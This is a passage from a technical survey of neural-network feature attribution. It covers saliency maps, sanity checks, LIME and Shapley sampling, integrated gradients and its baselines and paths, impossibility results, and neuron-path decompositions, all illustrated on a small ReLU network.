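The smoothed gradient changes gradually and gives x₂ a nonzero score at (1, 4). In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, lowering β recovered the original map from a manipulated image, and the smoothed maps were much harder to attack directly. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, protected the maps about as well, but it typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the softplus version needs one.

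The price is exactness. The softplus copy has a score of 2.76 at (1, 4) instead of 3, and its gradient is not the weight vector of any region of the original network. Whether that makes it a worse explanation depends on the size of the changes the reader cares about. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which is the average of

(I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

over a chosen distribution of changes I, where φ is the attribution. For changes that stay inside the region, the exact gradient has an infidelity of 0. For larger changes a smoothed gradient can do better, because the attribution that minimizes this measure is itself a weighted average of gradients around the input.

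Another approach is to change the network. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that networks that are more resistant to adversarial perturbations (small input changes designed to alter the predicted class) have more interpretable saliency maps. This helps a developer who can still choose which network to train, but it doesn't help explain a network already in use.

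### Maps that ignore the model

Modified backpropagation methods change the rules for sending a score backward through the network, usually because the resulting pictures look cleaner than those from a plain gradient. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. In the small network at (1, 4), C passes +1 back to A and −1 back to B. Guided backpropagation discards the −1, so only A's weights remain and the result is (−1, 1).

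If B's weight in C changes from −1 to −2, the score at (1, 4) falls to 2 and the true gradient becomes (−3, −1). The guided result is still (−1, 1), which has the wrong sign for x₂.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that hardly changes cannot explain what the network learned.

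Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a classifier for photographs, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. When they randomized layers, the gradient changed substantially, as it should. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers they randomized, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

For input times gradient and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately. The absolute values stayed correlated, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, because multiplying a random gradient by an image gives a noisy copy of the image. A black pixel with the value 0 also scores 0 whatever the network does. Someone who judged the maps by eye could have accepted them as explanations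 of a network that had lost much of what it learned.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests on eight methods. DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified gave different attributions when the weights were randomized.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* why one family of modified rules fails. Several methods, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use the z⁺ rule, which divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. In effect, each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Under fairly general conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank 1, so it turns every starting vector toward the same direction.

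An example with two units per layer shows this. Suppose each layer sends 0.7 of the first unit's score to the first unit of the layer below and 0.3 to the second, and sends 0.4 and 0.6 of the second unit's score to the same two units. After five layers, a score that starts entirely on the first unit is split 0.572 to 0.428, and one that starts entirely on the second is split 0.570 to 0.430. Even if the two starting units represented different classes, their explanations would be almost identical. If some of the fractions were negative, the difference between the classes could persist.

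Sixt and colleagues found the same behavior in networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. For one image, they used LRP to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and the absolute differences between the two maps summed to only 0.00037. In a test on 200 images, the methods that converge produced nearly the same map for the correct class as for a random one. Of the modified rules tested, only DeepLIFT remained sensitive to the later layers, because its positive and negative scores can affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

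They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. The original result was therefore overstated, but the main criticism still holds, because the correct maps do not change when the last layer has random weights.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the randomization tests. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a good explanation of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too. Similar maps for the two networks therefore prove little about the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they joined two small photographs from different groups of classes, and only the photograph from the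 first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

This is a fair criticism of the test, though the evidence is mostly example maps. It does not show that guided backpropagation can explain a particular class. Yona and Greenfeld compared differently trained networks, whose early layers could differ, and guided backpropagation does respond to early layers. Sixt and colleagues changed only the class and kept the network and image fixed. A method that returns the same map for a cat and a spaniel can locate the animals, but it cannot explain why the network chose one over the other.

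In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain why the maps look so convincing. They prove that in a random network with one wide hidden layer, these methods approximately return the input itself. A unit tends to be active when its weight vector points to the same side as the input, so the sum of the active units' weight vectors points roughly in the input's direction. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show which input information the network uses, and should not be used as importance scores. They also cite work by Binder and colleagues in which randomization tests and pixel-removal tests produced different rankings of the methods.

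Sarpong and Commey argue that every failure of attribution comes from using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. That describes saturation well but understates the problem with guided backpropagation. Its users generally want to know how the pixels affect the class score, and it can get the sign of that effect wrong.

### Surrogates and sampling

LIME and sampled Shapley values don't use gradients, but their results depend on the user's choices and on random sampling. Two people can explain the same decision with LIME and get different weights because they picked different neighborhood widths σ.

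The small network has two features, so there are only four combinations of present and absent, and we can see the effect of the width σ without random sampling. With absent features set to 0, the score is 3 with both features present, 1 with only x₁, 5 with only x₂, and 1 with neither. If σ is very small, the combination with both features absent has almost no influence on the fit, and the fitted weights approach (−2, 2). If σ is very large, all four combinations count equally and the weights approach (−1, 3). Both results are correct fits for the way σ weights the combinations.

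A surrogate fitted directly to feature values has the same difficulty. Hold x₁ at 1 and fit a straight line to the score over evenly spread values of x₂ around 4:

| Range of x₂ | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 0 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.16 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.27 |
| −4 to 12 | 0.17 |

Over the narrowest range, the slope matches the gradient and saturates in the same way. As the range widens, it first takes in the rise between 1 and 3, then more of the flat stretches, which dilute the effect of the rise on the slope. No single width is correct, so the slope means little unless the range used to compute it is also given.

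Random sampling makes the fitted slope vary between runs, even when the sampling range stays the same. With three samples of x₂ at 3.5, 4 and 5, the slope is 0. With samples at 2, 4 and 5, it is 0.36.

Sampled Shapley values vary for a similar reason. Starting from (0, 0) in the small network, switching on x₁ first and x₂ second gives x₂ a contribution of 2. The opposite order gives it 4. The exact Shapley value is the average, 3, so an estimate from a single random order is always off by 1. Averaging over M random orders reduces the typical error to 1/√M, which is 0.1 for 100 orders and 0.05 for 400. In a network with hundreds of features, the samples cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so estimates can differ widely between runs, as they did for LIME in Barua and colleagues' tests.

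More samples reduce this variation, but they do not determine the right width or make a straight line fit a curved function, which was LIME's problem in the comparison with OpenBox. Many of the samples are also unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with gray patches or a loan applicant with an impossible combination of age and years in work. The network's output on these samples may have little to do with its output on real cases. Someone can also deliberately build a model for which surrogate explainers give misleading explanations.

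Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the number of samples, the random seeds and an estimate of the variance. They also distinguish instability, where LIME gives two different rankings with the same settings, from disagreement, where LIME and saliency give different rankings. Methods that disagree may both be correct, since they compute different quantities.

### Testing whether attributions are reliable

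Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary network, so researchers have relied on indirect tests. The usual one deletes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the prediction falls. But deletion creates unnatural inputs, which alone may lower the prediction. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test (2018) addresses this by training a new network on the altered images and comparing its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with randomly deleted pixels. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than random deletion. However, the retrained network may use pixels that the original one ignored, so ROAR partly measures how much information remains in the images.

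The tests also rank attribution methods differently. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. Bastings and colleagues propose a more controlled test for text, in which researchers plant a shortcut word in the training data, confirm that the network relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks that word near the top. The right answer is then known, though only for the planted kind of reliance.

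*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is no agreement on which question a saliency map should answer. "Why a dog?", "Why a husky?" and "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" are different questions. Fur, for example, may be good evidence for a dog but useless for telling two breeds apart. Most existing tests of saliency maps track only the predicted class's score. Elisha and colleagues propose alternatives, including one that removes the highlighted regions step by step and tracks the difference between the probabilities of two classes.

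For the gradient, the first two questions differ in whether we take the slope of the husky score or the slope of the husky score minus the shih-tzu score. A feature that raises both scores equally has a positive gradient for the husky score and a gradient of 0 for the difference.

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tested whether attribution scores show how a feature's effect changes with context. The experiment used 135 linear, tree-based and neural classifiers, trained on forest-cover records with two added features, a candidate and a context. Depending on the task, switching the context was meant to preserve the candidate's effect, remove it or reverse it. Models do not always learn the intended effect, so *DECAF* used each model's predictions on new data to check what that model had learned. SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.781 with how far the models preserved the effect, but −0.205 with how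 far they reversed it.

A feature can have the same score in one context whether its effect persists or reverses in another, so the low figure does not mean that the SHAP values were wrong. DECAF reveals two versions of an input step by step, one with the feature and one without, and records whether the difference between their scores has the same sign as the final difference. Its correlation with reversal was 0.987, which is expected because it was designed to detect reversal.

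A second test, on 72 image classifiers, compared cases in which changing a photograph's background had moved the score by nearly the same amount. DECAF identified the type of behavior in 96.4% of these cases, and the size of the response alone did so in 35.0%. That 35% is close to guessing, because there were three types and the sizes were deliberately matched, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two would rank on unmatched cases. It does confirm that a large response can accompany quite different behavior, including a strong reaction that appears when an image is partly revealed and disappears once the whole image is visible.

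## Adding up gradients along an input path

The gradient at the input misses any effect that has already leveled off there. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the gradient at every point on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. It averages these gradients and multiplies each feature's average by the distance the feature moved:

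φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats the two factors separately. The average gradient measures a feature's effect along the line, and the distance gives more weight to features far from their baseline values. A feature at its baseline value always gets a score of 0.

### Completeness and the other axioms

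Let g(α) be the score at the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), so

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

which is completeness. In a ReLU network, g has corners where units switch, but it has no jumps and only finitely many corners, so the result still holds.

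The derivation fails if the line runs along a border between linear regions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂), whose partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The small network has the same problem at the input (1, 1), because the line from (0, 0) lies on A's border. Treating A as off gives attributions of (0, 0), and treating it as on gives (−1, 1). Both add up to the correct total of 0.

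Attributions can also jump from one side of such a line to the other. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, use the function |x₁ − x₂| with a baseline of zeros. x₁ gets −1 at an input just above the diagonal and +1 at an input just below it, however close together the two inputs are. Averaging gradients along a straight path makes sudden changes less common than with the plain gradient but does not rule them out.

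Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method for its axioms, because they found that empirical tests could not separate a bad attribution from a badly behaved model. Besides completeness, integrated gradients satisfies:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. DeepLIFT and LRP fail this.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets 0.
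- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies these axioms. They argued that the first three axioms and completeness leave only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from the baseline to the input, and that symmetry then leaves only the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report counterexamples to both steps. For example, symmetry restricts the path only when two features start at equal values and end at equal values, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others.

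Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the claim by adding an axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to be the same whether a temperature is in Fahrenheit or Celsius. With this axiom, integrated gradients is the only symmetric method among those that use a single monotone path, on which no feature reverses direction. They also characterize integrated gradients by how it splits a product between features. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Both splits are defensible, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

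### ExactLine

Most software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to compute it exactly for a ReLU network. The paper's algorithm, ExactLine, splits the line wherever a unit switches on or off.

In the first layer, each unit's z changes at a constant rate along the line. If z is q at the baseline and r at the input, it reaches zero at

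α = −q / (r − q)

ExactLine computes this point for every unit, keeps those between 0 and 1, and sorts them to divide the path into pieces. Within each piece, the second layer's z values also change at a constant rate, so the algorithm repeats the calculation there, and then for each later layer. Each final piece has one gradient, so the integral becomes a finite sum of each piece's gradient times the change in the feature within it.

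For the small network with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 4), B's z goes from −4 to 1, so it reaches zero at α = 4/5. A's z goes from 0 to 3, so A is on for the whole line after the starting point. C's z stays above zero throughout. The line therefore has two pieces:

| Piece | Share of the line | Gradient | Contribution to x₁ | Contribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0.8, 3.2) | 80% | (−1, 1) | −0.8 | 3.2 |
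| (0.8, 3.2) to (1, 4) | 20% | (−2, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | −1.2 | 3.2 |

The attributions sum to 2, the input's score of 3 minus the baseline's score of 1. Feature x₂ has the larger attribution, even though its gradient at the input is 0.

Sampling can be inaccurate even on this line. Averaging the gradient at four evenly spaced points that end at the input gives (−1.25, 3). Five points happen to give the exact answer, but six give (−1.33, 2.67). Sotoudeh and Thakur also saw results that were accurate by chance, so in their tests of sample sizes they required the result to stay accurate with up to five more samples.

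Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 samples, or more if the attributions don't add up to approximately the right total. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this rule on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with a black image as the baseline. Compared with the exact values, the sampled attributions had a mean relative error of 25% for the small network, 24% for the medium one and 45% for the large one.

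These errors can pass the check because it tests only the total. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and positive and negative errors across them cancel in the sum.

Sotoudeh and Thakur then measured how many samples it takes to stay within 5% of the exact values. They compared the usual left sum, which uses the gradient at the start of each interval, with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at its two ends. These are the averages, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000 samples:

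| Network | Pieces in the exact sum | Samples, left sum | Samples, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The trapezoidal rule needed fewer samples on average, though it was less accurate for some images. A few hundred samples were usually enough, so the large errors came mainly from a rule that let users stop sampling too early. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running ExactLine on a test set to find how many samples a network needs, then using that number in practice.

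### The choice of baseline

Even when the integral is computed exactly, the attributions depend on the baseline. Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 3) leaves the total to explain at 2, because the score is 1 at both points. But the whole line from (2, 3) to the input (1, 4) lies in the input's own linear region, where the gradient is (−2, 0). Feature x₁ falls by 1 along this line, so its attribution is (−1) × (−2) = 2, and x₂ gets 0. The attributions therefore change from (−1.2, 3.2) to (2, 0), which reverses the sign for x₁.

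Both results are correct. The input's x₁ is higher than at (0, 0), which lowered the score, and lower than at (2, 3), which raised it. A lender explaining a refusal would have to choose whether to compare the applicant with an empty form, an average customer or someone it only just approved, and it could not derive that choice from the network.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. They add the second condition because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant", and attributions relative to that baseline would partly describe the microscope. They acknowledge that an image of random noise would also qualify.

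A black baseline works poorly for dark objects because their pixels are at or near their baseline values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets where integrated gradients marks the jets as unimportant, even though they are what the network is classifying.

One response is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients draws them from the training data, and *FRInGe* (2026) describes it as more stable in practice. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) objects to counting all baselines equally and weights them separately for each input. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws baselines from the line between an initial baseline and the input, which takes less computation.

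Averaging makes the result depend less on any single baseline, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines. It can also hide disagreement between them. The average for the two baselines above is (0.4, 1.6), so x₁ gets a small positive score even though its separate scores are −1.2 and 2.

### The choice of path

With the baseline fixed, the path can still vary. These paths all run from (0, 0) to (1, 4):

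| Path | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −1.2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| x₁ moves first, then x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ moves first, then x₁ | −2 | 4 | 2 |

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, use this fact to separate the choice of baseline from the choice of path. Changing the baseline can change the total attribution, while changing the path only redistributes it among the features. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, every path gives the same attributions. Path dependence therefore comes entirely from interactions between features.

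A path that leaves the box between the baseline and the input can give a nonzero score to a feature that did not change. Suppose the baseline is (1, 0), so x₁ has the same value at both ends. The straight line gives x₁ a score of 0. If the path instead lowers x₁ to 0, raises x₂ to 4 and then returns x₁ to 1, x₁ gets a score of −2.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several of the many paths researchers have proposed, including one that moves the features with the smallest gradients first and one that gradually sharpens a blurred image. Other paths use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic, because a half-darkened photograph may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

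In Geodesic Integrated Gradients, Salek and Enguehard use the network's gradients to choose a path that avoids steep regions as far as possible. On photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, masking the pixels this method ranked highest reduced the predicted probability more than masking those chosen by the other methods they tested.

Salek and Enguehard justify the path with a new axiom, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in the score. The straight line in the small network fails this, since 1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4 and the score changes by only 2. They regard such cancellation as misleading and claim that their paths satisfy the axiom, but some functions have no path that satisfies it. For f = x₁ − x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the attributions (1, −1), although the score does not change. These opposing attributions describe the model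 correctly.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, prove that for a fixed path, the path integral is the only way to divide the credit that satisfies a set of axioms including linearity. Any other division therefore violates at least one of the axioms. For example, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a method that divides each small change in the score in proportion to the squared gradients. On the straight line in the small network, this gives (0.8, 1.2). The total is still 2, but the method isn't linear, and x₁ gets positive credit although its gradient is negative along the whole line.

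Zhang and colleagues choose the path using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least effort. They train a generative model to turn random noise into realistic images, then run it backward from the input to a matching noise image, which gives the path between the two. They note that under ideal transport the path is straight, so the method reduces to integrated gradients with a baseline chosen for each image.

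Kavak and Wachinger tested whether the learned paths and matched baselines help. They used two image generators, three photograph datasets, two classifiers and nine quality measures, which gave 48 comparisons per generator. They first replaced each path with a straight line between the same endpoints. For one generator, a diffusion model, the straight lines did significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. For the other, PixelDiT, they did better in 10 and worse in 13. Kavak and Wachinger then gave each image a baseline generated for a different image, which improved the results in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened them in 7.

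They then drew a straight line from a single image of random noise, without using a generator. This beat the diffusion paths in 40 of 48 comparisons and lost in none, and it beat the PixelDiT paths in 23 and lost in 5. Averaging over 16 noise images did best, ranking first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures. It took 16 times as many gradients as a single path, but using the same number on 16 different paths from one noise image gave clearly worse results.

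This is good evidence that the gains came from replacing the black baseline rather than from the curved paths, but weaker evidence that noise is the right baseline. Five of the nine measures replace pixels with the dataset's average color, which is closer to the average of the noise images than to black. A noise baseline may score higher on those measures partly because it resembles the replacement color.

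### The impossibility theorem

A feature can get a positive attribution even when raising it would lower the score, and an attribution of zero even when it affects the score, though people often assume otherwise. In the small network with the baseline (2, 3), x₁ gets +2, but raising x₁ at the input lowers the score. Feature x₂ gets 0, although setting x₂ to 0 lowers the score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are general. They consider a user who wants to know how the score responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value. The user has two candidate answers, such as "rising" and "falling", and sees only the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the user's method of deciding by how often it recognizes each kind of behavior, in the worst case over all the models under consideration.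 The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the worst-case chance of recognizing the first behavior and sensitivity is that of recognizing the second. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, so the attribution provides no improvement over guessing.

The theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Here "linear" means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. There are two further assumptions:

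- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline puts some weight on values more than δ away.
- The possible models include every function that behaves in the specified way near the input and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this.

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. For example, suppose there is one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model is f(x) = 2x. The second rises with a slope of 4 until x = 0.75, where it reaches 3, and then falls with a slope of −4. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input. Completeness requires the attribution to equal this total change, so both get an attribution of 2, even though the first is rising near the input and the second is falling.

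Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough δ, the plain gradient always distinguishes a model that responds to the feature from one that barely does. Complete and linear methods can fail even when δ is that small, because they depend on the model's behavior at the baseline, far from the input.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions fail on ordinary trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They changed each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case, and the results for integrated gradients depended on which of two baselines they used. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes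 did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance, but each feature was a single pixel, and few people would ask about the effect of one pixel.

Their remedy is to state the question precisely and then test the model directly. To find out whether a feature affects the output, for example, run the model on n random values of that feature. If the output's slope never exceeds L, a change of size ε has to be spread over some width, so random samples will probably hit it. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change of at least ε with probability

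1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 runs give a 90% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features that needs about 20,000 runs.

ExactLine can answer the same question for a ReLU network and a single feature without sampling or a limit on the slope. The user draws the line by varying that feature and holding the others fixed, and ExactLine returns every linear piece of the score along it. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. As they varied the distance to an approaching plane, they found a stretch where the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one and back. The evenly spaced samples they used for comparison missed it.

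## Splitting the output over neuron paths

Integrated gradients uses only the gradients along a line through input space, so its result gives no information about the hidden units. The score of a ReLU network also splits exactly over neuron paths, the chains of connected hidden units from input to output. This split needs no baseline and can show opposite effects that cancel in the gradient. But even a modest network has far too many paths to list, so any readable explanation leaves out almost all of them.

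### The expansion

A ReLU acts as a gate: ReLU(z) = z · φ(z), where φ(z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a network with two hidden layers, putting the first layer's formula into the second and the second into the output gives

f(x) = Σₖ Σⱼ φₖφⱼ · vₖ · uₖⱼ · (wⱼ · x + bⱼ) + Σₖ φₖ · vₖ · cₖ + d

First-layer unit j has weights wⱼ and constant bⱼ. Second-layer unit k has weight uₖⱼ on unit j, constant cₖ, and weight vₖ in the output. The output has constant d.

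Each term in the double sum belongs to one neuron path. It is the product of the first-layer unit's z and the weights along the rest of the path, and it is zero unless every unit on the path is on. The remaining terms contain the constants added after the first layer. Lim and colleagues give the same expansion for any number of layers.

A neuron path consists of one unit from each layer, so the number of paths is the product of the layer widths, m₁ × m₂ × … × m_N. A network with ten layers of 100 units has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, paths. If half the units in each layer are on, about 10¹⁷ of those paths contribute. Backpropagation sums their contributions without listing the paths, because it totals everything that reaches a unit before moving to the next layer. Computing the gradient this way takes far less work than computing every path's contribution separately.

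The small network has 2 × 1 = 2 paths. At (1, 4) the expansion is:

| Term | Formula while all units are on | Value at (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Path A–C | −x₁ + x₂ | 3 |
| Path B–C | −x₁ − x₂ + 4 | −1 |
| Constant of C | 2 | 2 |
| Constant of the output | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −2x₁ + 5 | 3 |

Feature x₂ has a weight of 1 along path A–C and −1 along path B–C. These weights cancel in the gradient, but the expansion still shows that the network uses x₂, because an unused feature would have a weight of 0 on every path.

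It also shows that setting x₂ to 0 lowers the score by 2 because this removes both the 3 from A–C and the −1 from B–C.

### Choosing a few paths

Lim and colleagues use "path" in a looser sense, so one explanation can contain many neuron paths. A one-way path has at most one unit per layer, while a multi-way path can have several. The formula of a multi-way path is the sum of the formulas of the neuron paths inside it. In the small network, the multi-way path {A, B, C} has the formula −2x₁ + 4.

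A path is complete if it has a unit in every hidden layer. An incomplete path covers only the upper layers. In the lower layers, the method keeps every unit and uses the ordinary gradient. The path {C} is incomplete, and its weights are (−2, 0), the same as the gradient of the whole network.

The selection algorithm starts at the last hidden layer and works down:

1. Multiply each unit's output by its weight toward every class.
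2. Apply a softmax across the classes. The result for the target class is the unit's importance.
3. Keep the units with the highest importance, up to a maximum number called the width. Drop any whose importance is not above a threshold α.
4. Move down one layer, using only the weights that run through the units already kept. Stop after a chosen number of layers, called the depth.

Lim and colleagues set α to 1 divided by the number of classes, which is the importance of a unit that favors no class.

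With only one output, the paper sets a unit's contribution to s for the positive class and −s for the negative class, so the unit's importance is eˢ / (eˢ + e⁻ˢ). At (1, 4), C contributes 4 and has an importance of 0.9997. One layer down, A contributes 3 and B contributes −1, so their importances are 0.998 and 0.119. The paper incorrectly reports 0.953 for A and 0.269 for B, the values its formula would give if the negative class's contribution were 0 instead of −s. The error doesn't affect which unit is selected, because A is above the threshold of ½ and B is below it either way. With a depth of 2 and a width of 1, the algorithm selects A–C.

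The explanation for x₂ therefore depends on the depth. At depth 1 the path is {C} and x₂ has no effect, while at depth 2 the path is {A, C} and x₂ has a weight of 1.

Lim and colleagues prefer A–C because they consider the full formula inconsistent. They say that A–C with the constants added puts the input in the positive class, while B–C with the same constants puts it in the negative class, so their sum conveys a mixed message. (B–C actually gives 0, which is on the boundary.) But the message is mixed because the network has evidence for both classes. B lowers the score, and a user needs to know that to judge how close the decision was.

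Leaving B out also changes the total, since A–C and the constants add up to 4 instead of 3. Without B, the method explains (1, 4) with −x₁ + x₂ + 1, the formula the network uses in the neighboring region across B's border. Its weights of (−1, 1), the same as guided backpropagation's, are correct for the path A–C but are not the network's slopes at (1, 4).

This is the main weakness of the approach. Each term in the expansion is exact, but a selection of terms does not reproduce the score, and nothing in the expansion determines which terms to select. The error can be much larger than 1. Suppose we add two first-layer units, D and E, that both compute ReLU(x₁) and feed into C with weights of 10 and −10. They always cancel, so the network computes the same function as before. But at (1, 4), D contributes 10, more than any other first-layer unit, so with a width of 1 the algorithm now selects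 D–C. According to this explanation, increasing x₁ by 1 raises the score by 10, when it actually lowers the score by 2.

Path selection therefore fails implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients. Giving different explanations for networks with different wiring is reasonable for someone studying the wiring, but not for a loan applicant, because the explanation has the wrong sign. A trained network is unlikely to contain an exact pair like D and E, but A and B already partly cancel, and the algorithm doesn't check how much the paths it drops would have changed the result.

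Selection makes it possible to split an explanation into parts, which a single heat map cannot do. Lim and colleagues started a separate path from each selected unit in the top layer of an image classifier. For a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another the ear. In a photograph of two huskies, separate paths highlighted the left and right dogs. When the network misclassified a mantis as a prison, the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars. These individual pictures were chosen as illustrations, so they show what the method can find but not how often it finds it.

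They also report that each class has its own set of frequently selected units, with little overlap even between huskies and red foxes. This is partly because the weights from each unit in the last hidden layer to the classes are the same for every image, so a unit with a large weight toward "husky" will appear repeatedly in explanations of huskies.

### Insertion and deletion

For a numerical comparison, Lim and colleagues used two tests that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in order of their attribution, highest first. The deletion test starts from the full image and removes pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the curve of the network's performance against the share of pixels changed. With a good ranking, the curve should rise early in the insertion test and fall early in the deletion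 test, giving a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

The main experiment used VGG-16, a convolutional network for photographs, with ten ImageNet classes. Convolution and pooling are linear once the input is fixed, so the path formulas carry over. Two further experiments used ResNet-18 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-18 insertion | ResNet-18 deletion | CIFAR-10 insertion | CIFAR-10 deletion |
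|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.822 | 0.255 | 0.580 | 0.210 | 0.518 | 0.198 |
| Input times gradient | 0.883 | 0.215 | 0.689 | 0.180 | 0.742 | **0.142** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 | 0.713 | **0.172** | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.924 | **0.168** | 0.704 | 0.181 | 0.772 | 0.163 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.920 | 0.275 | 0.732 | 0.225 | 0.677 | 0.386 |
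| Guided GradCAM | 0.928 | 0.438 | 0.762 | 0.246 | 0.683 | 0.396 |
| Selected neuron paths | **0.936** | 0.179 | **0.805** | 0.179 | **0.833** | 0.239 |

Blur Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result of guided backpropagation by a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

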